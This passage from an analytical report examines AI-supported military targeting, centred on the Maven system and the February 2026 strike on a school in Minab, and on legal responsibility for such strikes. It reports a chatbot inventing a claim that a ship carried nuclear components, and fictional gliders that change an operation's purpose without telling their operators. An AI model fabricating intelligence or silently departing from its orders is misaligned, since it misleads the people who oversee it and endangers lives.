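The U.S. Air Force had already started work on doctrine. Its *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025) announced guidance on using AI across the service's main missions. Training was at an earlier stage. The Chief Master Sergeant of the Air Force (CMSAF), its senior enlisted leader, promised all airmen basic AI literacy, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CMSAF* gave no start date for the courses. Mucheberger's experience suggests that battle managers also need lessons on ships, satellites and the other systems that software may recommend.

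Giving a software agent a permission means giving it the right to make a decision. An agent that helps plan an air attack might need to reserve a tanker, move a satellite's sensors or start a cyberattack, and someone currently has the authority to make each of those decisions. A commander could let the agent reserve a tanker for ten minutes without asking, since the tanker can easily be released. Moving a satellite's sensors could require a named officer's approval because other forces depend on them, and the general could keep the authority to start cyberattacks. Granting each permission to a particular version of the software would also make sense, so that it lapses when another firm's tool takes over.

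The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* calls for moving from deliberate experimentation to using AI across the whole service. In GovCIO Media's *Air Force Pushes ‘AI-First’ Strategy*, the service says it aims for "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist".

The Air Force could collect better evidence without taking much longer. The sprints already bring crews, software and simulators together for two weeks, when it could vary the order of the runs, hide the origin of each plan from the judges and record every tool's score. The amount of evidence needed depends on what a tool is allowed to do. An agent that can redirect aircraft by itself needs more evidence than a tool that suggests weapons to an officer who has time to check the suggestions. The scores announced so far come from tools that only made suggestions.

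## AI-supported targeting in war and the strike on the Minab school

American forces already use software to plan real attacks. The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, combines intelligence, proposes targets and plans strikes. The US military relied on it from the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, 28 February 2026. That day two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Reporters have since reconstructed much of how the school became a target, mainly from the accounts of anonymous officials.

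### From a drone's camera to a strike

The system grew out of Project Maven, the 2017 drone-video programme. Google worked on it until 2018, then withdrew after protests, and Palantir took its place. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the present system, drawing largely on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

Suppose a drone films a missile launcher in a field. Maven puts the sighting on one map with radar signals, satellite images and electronic communications, and can list the launcher as a possible target. It then identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and drafts a course of action, including the direction of approach and the weapon. An officer chooses the target and the strike by clicking on a screen. After the attack, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

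Officers used to consult eight or nine systems for all this, according to Stanley. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, gives a similar count of "six, eight, ten". One screen is easier to use, but an officer who checked several systems might have noticed when two of them disagreed.

Accounts differ on how much of this work a language model did. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and Klare reports that commanders could use the two together to list targets by type and rank them by importance. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and only helps identify points of interest. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous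 weapons and domestic surveillance, and brought in OpenAI and others.

How people approve a strike depends on whether the target is mobile, like a launcher that may drive away within minutes, or fixed, like a naval base. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure for fixed sites. Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, keeps a long list of these sites, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images.

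A commander then decides whether to attack. In a further check, called target vetting, staff test whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. According to The Decoder, this check is optional. These steps are part of target development, the stage at which staff establish what an object is and whether they may lawfully attack it.

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. A person is therefore in the loop for every strike, at least formally. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

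### 13,000 targets in 38 days

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. According to a White House count of 8 April, they struck more than 13,000 in 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, puts the total at 13,500 and reports that Maven supported almost all of the strikes.

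The war also increased use of the software. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official as saying that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. So at least half of its users in September had less than nine months' experience with it. People need time to learn when a system is reliable, and many of these users were learning this during a war.

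Some of the gains from speed are hard to dispute. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it takes to send a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by a serving US Air Force officer, reports this as a safety benefit for American crews. Faster warnings may save lives, even if some prove unnecessary and lead crews to take a detour.

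The value of striking targets faster is less clear. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the target list "had been mostly exhausted". The war was still going on in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The number of targets struck measures activity, like the 6,000 solutions an hour in the Air Force trials. It doesn't show how many of the targets mattered, or how many matched their descriptions on the list.

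### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building in Minab once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. On 11 March The New York Times reported that satellite images showed the building had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

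*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a longer investigation that Bloomberg published on 18 September. Bloomberg found playground markings in an image from 2018. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

American databases still listed the building as a military site. The New York Times reported in March, citing people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry, that the Defense Intelligence Agency had passed the site to Central Command with a code marking it as a target. Officers there used the agency's data to create the coordinates. The agency had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles, and had not treated Iran's navy as a priority.

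Its main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes, and the automated replacement is years late. The Decoder takes these details from a Los Angeles Times report. According to the same report, target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

Bloomberg reported on 26 June 2026 that at least one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019. The analyst used a digital tool that was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Los Angeles Times account may be the same report rather than independent confirmation, because in The Decoder's summary the intelligence agency answers questions from Bloomberg.

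The Decoder also reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the playground was already there, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Someone still had to examine the imagery and ask what the building was. Albergotti points out that reviewers who did not compare new images with older ones had little reason to doubt the label.

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July 2026) revisits an earlier CNN report that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

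According to Bloomberg's sources, staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes, where it had once taken hours. Somebody then approved the strike, but no published account names the officer or describes what they saw. It is also unclear whether anyone ordered target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

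Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked about the building, but none reviewed it before the missiles were launched. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reported in July that Central Command's team of such specialists had shrunk from ten people to one. The Pentagon had ended the programme behind these teams in 2025. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes the programme's plans for more thorough preparation before attacks, including live maps of where civilians were.

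The two Tomahawk missiles seem to have gone where officers aimed them. Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 other structures in the compound next door. Nothing in the published evidence points to a fault in the missiles.

Lack of time is a weaker excuse here than it was on USS Vincennes, where the captain had minutes at most. The building had been a school for years, and the United States chose the day on which the war began. If an analyst needed half an hour to check one target against recent images and public maps, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one ten-hour day for fifty analysts. The New York Times reports that two intelligence agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands to help develop targets. They had other work, but Maven had saved hours of staff time on every target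 list, and staff could have used some of that time to check targets.

According to The Decoder, American staff reviewed the Minab site several times without correcting its entry. Repeated reviews don't help much if every reviewer consults the same record. Similarly, a short list of options is of little use if one missing fact makes them all unsound.

### The number of dead

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Amnesty International gives 156, more than 120 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 in September, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had earlier cited a reported 168 pupils, teachers, staff and relatives, according to The News. Iranian officials put the total at 175 or more, and Iranian state media reported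 168 children and 14 adults.

The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children, so somebody may have misread one report when writing another. The lower figures are also more consistent with each other. American senators have pointed out that if more than 175 people died, the strike harmed more civilians than any other single incident involving US forces since 1991, when American bombs hit an Iraqi shelter by mistake and killed more than 400 people.

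### What went wrong

People familiar with the inquiry have given different explanations at different times. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that the cause was more likely a human error common in war. A week later, on 18 March, Albergotti reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign held the same view. They blamed the people who compile target lists for failing to notice changes in the images or public information about the school.

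This explanation has a good precedent. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. They made much the same mistake as the staff in 2026, although the planners in 1999 had nothing like Maven.

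In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes: bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on Maven. Some users at Central Command had expected the software to flag stale records or contradictions, although it isn't clear why.

This differs from the automation bias that researchers measure in experiments, because these users apparently believed a check had taken place when it hadn't. Training could correct that belief more easily than it could make people more sceptical, because trainers only have to tell users what the software does.

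A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
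| Staff failed to keep the database current | The building was on target lists before Central Command relied on Maven, and staff using older tools missed similar errors | The entry's editing history and earlier target lists |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Reviewers skipped checks they used to make, especially on targets that Maven recommended | Logs of which files reviewers opened and for how long, the inquiry's interviews, and training material |
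| Maven worked as the government had ordered | Maven displayed the record as supplied, with any warning about its age, and had no requirement to look for errors | The contract and a reconstruction of the screens officers saw |

These explanations are compatible. By every account, the database entry was wrong, and the strike probably would not have happened if it had been correct. Palantir's software may have met the contract, as the company says, even if people expected more from it than the contract required, as Bloomberg's sources say.

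The main dispute is over how much difference Maven made. On this question, Bloomberg's account is stronger evidence than the March statements, because its sources took part in a nearly complete review, while the earlier officials were describing preliminary findings. But Bloomberg's sources are unnamed, and nobody outside the government has published the document they described.

CNN's report about the bypassed warnings complicates the matter. If the approving commanders saw that the data was old and went ahead, haste would be a better explanation than trust in software. If the warnings stayed in the databases and never appeared in Maven, officers who worked only from its screen could have approved the site without knowing the data was old. A reconstruction of the screen would quickly settle this and show whether Palantir's defence is sound.

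Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is probably true of software instructed to run such checks, but nobody seems to have used Maven to run them on 28 February.

AI can also introduce new errors. Torpey describes a separate case in which a chatbot told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The chatbot had made this up, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. A better database would have prevented the strike on the school, but it would not necessarily have prevented the chatbot's error.

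### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026, according to O'Connor. A general from outside Central Command submitted a version of them in a report in April, and Central Command has held the report since. An American official told CNN that further work on failures going back years had caused the delay. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months.

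Members of Congress have pressed the Pentagon several times to release the findings of its investigation into the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that more than two dozen senators asked for an unclassified version on 13 July. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date.

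Two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also describes this plan. The elections have passed, and no report has appeared.

American leaders have given conflicting accounts. President Trump blamed Iran in March and said in June, "I don't think it was us." Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. But satellite images published in March show a fenced-off building with its own entrances, and Reuters reported that archived pages from the school's website place it next to the compound. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, though the United States has not formally accepted responsibility. The UN mission found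 reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

After a strike, the military assesses the damage in three stages. It finished the first two within a week, and they indicated that American forces had hit the school. In the third, analysts study all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened. This review is separate from the inquiry and could have begun without waiting for it, but by early July nobody had ordered it. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike.

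An American official said that the independent inquiry replaced the third stage and that the two could not run together, but one of CNN's sources said both could have gone ahead. The sources also suggested that the third stage was omitted because a third-stage review in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job.

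The silence also affects later strikes. Central Command restricted the inquiry's interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still attacking Iran with the same databases. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. Officers can hardly calibrate their trust in a targeting system if they don't hear about its worst known failure.

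### More AI to check the targets

Central Command changed its procedures without waiting to publish the findings. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of modifications to the Maven software by 22 September. The reported changes allow Maven to reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also reportedly use more public information and review planned targets more strictly before anyone authorises a strike.

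If Bloomberg's sources are right, trust in AI partly caused the failure, and the military responded by giving AI more to do. This makes some sense, because software can compare 1,000 buildings with a public map without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and the map is independent of the database that contained the error. A person familiar with the work said the new features have already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many, or how often the software raised a false alarm.

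A hypothetical example shows what to look for in those figures. Suppose that ten of 1,000 planned targets are civilian buildings, and that the software flags nine of them, along with 5 per cent of the other targets. Analysts then have just under 60 cases to check, which takes about 30 hours at half an hour each, instead of 500 hours for all 1,000. But the software misses one civilian building, and staff may be less likely than before to check it themselves. In February some users wrongly believed that Maven checked for stale records. Now that it does, they have more reason to skip their own check.

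The software also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from a strike plan in Maven but nobody edits the original database entry, another headquarters may read the same mistake a year later. The analyst's 2019 note failed in this way because its correct information stayed in the wrong system.

Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, sees a shortage of targeting staff as part of the problem. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs. But he sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. Software that flags 60 buildings as doubtful is useful only if analysts know how to check them.

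### Gospel and Lavender

Israel was using AI to recommend targets before the war on Iran. Its Gospel system proposes buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It reported that, early in the war in Gaza, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

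The Israeli army denied using AI to identify fighters or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army's rules may well require this, but they don't show how long officers spent on these reviews, as logs would.

Nobody has reported a comparable review time for Minab, and a longer look at the same record might not have helped. The errors are of different kinds, because an analyst can check a photograph to see whether a building is a school, but often has to infer whether a man belongs to an armed group from his calls, contacts and movements, and there may be no photograph that settles it. The checks Central Command has added would therefore suit the buildings Gospel identifies much better than the people Lavender identifies.

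### What nobody outside can count

Most of the public evidence about Minab comes from people who spoke anonymously about a secret inquiry. Several news organisations have reported similar facts, but some may have spoken to the same few officials. The sources may also have their own interests. An officer might prefer to blame the software or an intelligence agency, and Palantir has a product to sell. The satellite images are the strongest evidence because other people can examine them. They show what the building was, but they don't show what anyone in Central Command knew about it.

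As with the shipboard and Patriot accidents, even a full account of Minab would not show whether Maven makes such strikes more or less common. Finding out would require counting the civilian sites that staff or software removed from the target lists before a strike. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers would have removed the building if they had known it was a school, so Central Command presumably has records of such removals.

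Evidence from earlier wars is no clearer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early version of Maven reduced harm to civilians in Somalia, where American forces began using it in December 2017. The article links Maven's introduction with an increase in harm. But Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia that year, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the software. The number of American strikes that Maven supported in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

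One attack in Syria in 2019 has become public. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to a survivor, the people inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two of them died, and the survivor lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, just as Aegis had correctly measured an airliner's altitude, but the commander could not know from that who was in the vehicle.

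## Who answers for a decision that a machine made or shaped

When the ground commander in Syria attacked the vehicle that Maven had detected, the decision was legally the commander's. Software can't stand trial or pay compensation, so a person or a state has to answer for what it contributes. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape blame for dead civilians on the grounds that the Gospel system had recommended the target, since people at several levels authorise each target. It is harder to say how much someone must have known or neglected before the law holds them responsible, and lawyers disagree about this in the case of the Minab school.

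### What an attacker must check

The principle of distinction allows attacks on fighters and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. In Minab, the naval base was a lawful target but the school next door was not. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March 2026, takes the detailed rules from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard the relevant articles as binding on every state. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". So a label that was correct in 2012 can't justify an attack in 2026. An attacker who doubts whether a school is in military use must presume that it isn't.

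Proportionality limits the incidental harm from attacks on lawful targets. A commander who wants to destroy a missile store on the base, and expects the blast to kill people next door, must judge whether those deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If her database describes the school as an empty barracks, she will expect no civilian deaths, so one wrong label can distort her judgement about every target near the school. The choice of weapon matters too. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found another American strike that day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, disproportionate because of the type of fragmentation weapon the attackers selected.

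Those who plan or approve an attack must also take precautions, including doing "everything feasible" to verify the target. What is feasible depends on time and resources. A Patriot crew with a minute to act can't order new satellite images, but staff preparing for a war that their own government will start can. Defenders have duties too, and the editor's introduction to Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) raises the question of why Iran put a school beside a military base. Even if Iran was at fault, the attacker still had to verify the target.

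Courts judge such decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg held that the German general Lothar Rendulic had committed no crime in devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly judged it necessary on the information he had. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia added a condition in the case of Stanislav Galić, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected when "making reasonable use of the information available". A commander who makes an honest mistake may still fail that test if he could easily have looked at a recent image and didn't.

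Trabucco and Larsen expect AI to increase the demand for certainty in targeting. The reported changes to Maven since the strike illustrate this. If software can now compare a building with public maps in seconds, officers can check every target this way. If an officer skips the check and another school is hit, that officer will have a weaker defence than the officers of February 2026 had.

Trabucco and Larsen also argue that a commander must stop using a system as soon as there is reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if superiors have ordered its use. It is hard to know when doubt has become reasonable. An officer who finds one error in 30 recommendations knows only that the true error rate is plausibly between 0.1 and 17 per cent.

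### A breach, a crime and a neglected duty

Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, points out that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. War crimes differ from other violations mainly in who answers for them and what a court or investigator would have to show about their state of mind.

| Kind of responsibility | Who answers | State of mind required | What it depends on at Minab |
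|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the law of war | The state | No intent; a failure to verify can be enough | Whether staff did everything feasible to check the building |
| War crime | An individual | Intent and knowledge under the Rome Statute; some lawyers accept recklessness for certain crimes | Whether anyone knew, or consciously risked, that the target was civilian |
| Command responsibility | A commander whose subordinates committed a crime | Knew or should have known of the crime | Whether a subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish |
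| Dereliction of duty | A member of the US armed forces | Knew or should have known of the duty, and neglected it | Which person had to update or check the record |

Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the law when its forces make an honest and reasonable mistake about a target. Just Security describes distinction as an objective rule that requires the target to be military in fact, but adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that it is. The dispute makes little difference in the Minab case if the belief about the target was unreasonable.

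The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally attack civilian objects. The United States is not a party, though the statute influences how its allies see such cases. The United States has its own war crimes statute, but Just Security notes that it excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks.

Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be held responsible for a subordinate's crime that he or she "should have known" about. Just Security describes command responsibility too narrowly, because it uses the Statute's test for civilian superiors, which requires that they knew of the crime or consciously disregarded clear information about it. Even under the broader test, a subordinate must have committed a crime, so command responsibility does not apply if everyone below the commander made an innocent mistake.

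Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, is the easiest of the criminal charges to prove because the prosecutor doesn't have to show that anyone meant to hit a school. The maximum confinement is two years, even for wilful dereliction that causes a death. The article applies only to uniformed personnel, so civilian analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, engineers at Palantir and the Secretary of Defense can't be charged with it.

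### The mistake at Minab

Just Security considers a failure of precaution likely. The school was in a fixed building, the United States could observe the area, and unclassified satellite images showed that the building's use had changed. Under American targeting doctrine, officers must confirm a target's current status and use all sources of intelligence, so Central Command could not simply accept another agency's label. The lawyers who review targets share that duty, although a lawyer given only the old label would have had no reason to object.

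The analysis casts much more doubt on a war crime, since nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. It recommends Article 92 as the more realistic basis for prosecution if investigators can trace the failure to one person. That may be difficult because the people who maintained the database, those who turned its entries into coordinates and the commander who approved the strike could each argue that checking the building was somebody else's job.

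In *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Asser Institute, 2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo agrees that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo considers the failure in the Minab strike so apparent that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff had not at least consciously accepted the risk. A Lawfare article also argues that individuals may be guilty if they were reckless enough, and mentions the duty to keep lists of protected sites up to date.

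The evidence from March does not seem strong enough to support Bo's inference. Anyone who opened a recent image would have noticed the painted playground, but that tells us nothing about what someone who never opened one intended. Failing to look can be reckless, but only if the person had some reason to think they needed to look.

The timing of the missiles could matter more than the database. Just Security counts three strikes on the compound, while most accounts count two on the school itself. After the first, the principal reportedly moved the pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room. Current Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight. If someone had learned that children were inside and let the next missile continue, the case would no longer be about a mistake. Nothing published suggests that anyone did, and the missiles may have arrived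 too close together for anyone to intervene. But if staff launched them all with no plan to reassess, that could be a separate failure of precaution.

### What the bypassed warnings change

After these analyses appeared, CNN reported in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about severely outdated intelligence. Just Security had written that a failure to keep intelligence current was unlikely to make commanders criminally responsible unless someone had specifically warned them about the misclassification. The reported warnings concerned possible targets in Iran generally, and as far as is known, none identified this building as a school. The one specific record, the analyst's 2019 note, never reached the planners.

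General warnings are legally awkward. Suppose a list contains 300 old entries, and experience suggests that one in 100 now describes a civilian building. A commander who attacks all 300 without checking can expect to hit three civilian buildings and has a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one, but the risk for any particular building is only 1 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the commander was nearly certain to destroy something civilian, while the defence could argue that the commander had good reason to think each target was military.

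Criminal law usually looks at the particular attack, which favours the defence on intent. Recklessness is a closer question, because it also depends on why someone took the risk, and the commanders were reportedly in a hurry. Accepting a 1 per cent chance of hitting a school could be reasonable if a missile were about to leave the building. The same risk would be much harder to justify if the target were an office block that would still be there tomorrow and half an hour's work could resolve the doubt.

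If the report is accurate, it strengthens the case for a breach by the state and could turn a negligent dereliction into a wilful one. It also makes a charge based on recklessness plausible against anyone who saw the warnings and chose to ignore them. It does much less to support a charge against an officer who worked only from Maven's screen, if the warnings never appeared there. *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, cites officials in the Pentagon inquiry as saying that several preventable failures combined. If so, the person who saw the warnings may not be the person who approved the strike on the school.

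### The UN mission's finding

In September, the UN mission identified the war crime at Minab as "launching an indiscriminate attack" that kills or injures civilians or damages civilian objects (quoted in Opinio Juris, *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis*, 2026). Rona explains that the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target. According to Zhang's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran That Killed 123 Children* (2026), the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" as civilian.

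The mission and Just Security disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Just Security mainly considered the Rome Statute's crime of intentionally attacking a civilian object. The mission chose a different crime, which the Rome Statute does not list separately and for which some lawyers think recklessness is enough. The mission also applied a lower standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", which can justify an investigation, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission found that the United States committed the crime, but only individuals can go to prison for it.

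Even so, "indiscriminate" is an odd description of a precise missile aimed at one building. The usual examples are shells fired into a town without being aimed at any military objective there. A defender of the mission could answer that an attacker has not really aimed at a military objective without making a serious effort to find out what the building is, however accurate the missile. That reading is possible, but it comes close to treating every badly verified strike as indiscriminate. Opinio Juris finds the mission's analysis unconvincing, and Rona thinks the mission could have said more to support its conclusion.

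The mission also lacked the American evidence. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack kills civilians. The Minab case supports this view, because the legal tests depend on what commanders knew, and most of the evidence of that is secret. The public evidence of a breach by the United States is much stronger than the public evidence of a crime by any individual.

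### Blaming the institution

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks the argument about AI's part in the strike distracts from the real problem. Crootof accepts that AI can add errors and multiply old ones, but says that the Pentagon designed the process that accepted bad data and that a human approver at the end of it is not a sufficient safeguard.

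In support, Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. After 2022 the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce such harm, then eliminated the positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Crootof wrote in April, before officials told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on Maven, but the argument is consistent with that report. If users believed that the software checked for stale records when it didn't, someone had trained them badly or failed to correct them.

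Crootof blames automation bias for the Vincennes disaster, arguing that Aegis displayed the airliner as a fighter, but a sailor made that identification. Correcting Crootof's mistake doesn't weaken the main argument and may even strengthen it, because the ship's procedures let one sailor's error reach the captain unchecked.

A weakness of blaming an institution is that individuals may go unpunished. After American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing at least 42 people, the US military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. It punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including seven children. Crootof accepts that people who did not act wilfully should not go to prison, but argues that this leaves a loophole for accidents. She proposes a system to compensate victims whether or not anyone committed a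 crime.

The loophole may be smaller at Minab than Crootof suggests. Crootof says that a state bears no legal responsibility without a wrongful act, but failing to take feasible precautions is itself a wrongful act, even if unintentional. That responsibility is difficult to enforce. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, eight years after their deaths and without admitting liability. A standing system could at least make payments faster and less dependent on relations between the two governments.

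### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a learning machine does if its makers and operators can neither predict nor control its behaviour. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmers may have warned that the machine would sometimes choose badly, the commander did not choose the particular target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can justly answer for each death.

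The usual reply is that someone always chose to field, authorise or rely on the machine. People are often responsible for taking risks even when they couldn't foresee the exact result. Suppose a commander sends out a system that mistakes one neutral vessel in 1,000 for an enemy, and it will meet 200 neutral vessels. The commander can't know which vessel is in danger, but can know that there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The commander is to blame for taking that risk if it was unreasonable. If it was reasonable, any resulting death is a tragedy for which the state should still compensate the family.

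This reply works well when somebody knows the error rate. It works less well when a system behaves in a new way that no test revealed, because the commander had no error rate to consider. But fielding a system without adequate tests is also a choice. The gap remains only when a machine passes thorough tests and then does something no reasonable person would have expected. This can happen, but people can also behave unexpectedly.

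Minab is not a good example of Sparrow's gap, because no published account suggests that Maven did anything unpredictable with the record. The problem is that many people each did a small part of the work, and perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to deserve serious punishment. The same was true of the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade, after which the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

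### Responsibility for the gliders

In Derwort's story, the gliders scare an enemy submarine away instead of attacking it, as the humans working with them expected. Nobody dies, so there is no crime to discuss. The commander still has to answer to superiors for the lost chance to sink the submarine, but can fairly say that the orders allowed the gliders to do what they did. Crootof's approach fits this case. The institution fielded machines that could change the purpose of an operation without telling anybody, and it should fix its orders whether or not it liked the result.

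Suppose that the enemy captain hears the active sonar, fires a torpedo along its bearing and sinks the Australian submarine waiting nearby. Sparrow would find a responsibility gap here, because the gliders chose the bluff, the submarine's captain never agreed to it, and the commander did not know it was possible.

The law of targeting gives the dead crew's families little help, because distinction and proportionality protect civilians, not a navy's own sailors. A military court could consider whether anyone neglected a duty, including the officer who accepted the gliders without trials of how they treated friendly submarines, the staff who gave the gliders authority over a crewed warship's position, and the commander who signed orders that did not require the gliders to report a change of plan. A person made each of these decisions, and the danger of using active sonar near a hidden submarine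 was well known. Even if nobody foresaw this bluff, it is hard to accept that nobody could have foreseen the loss.

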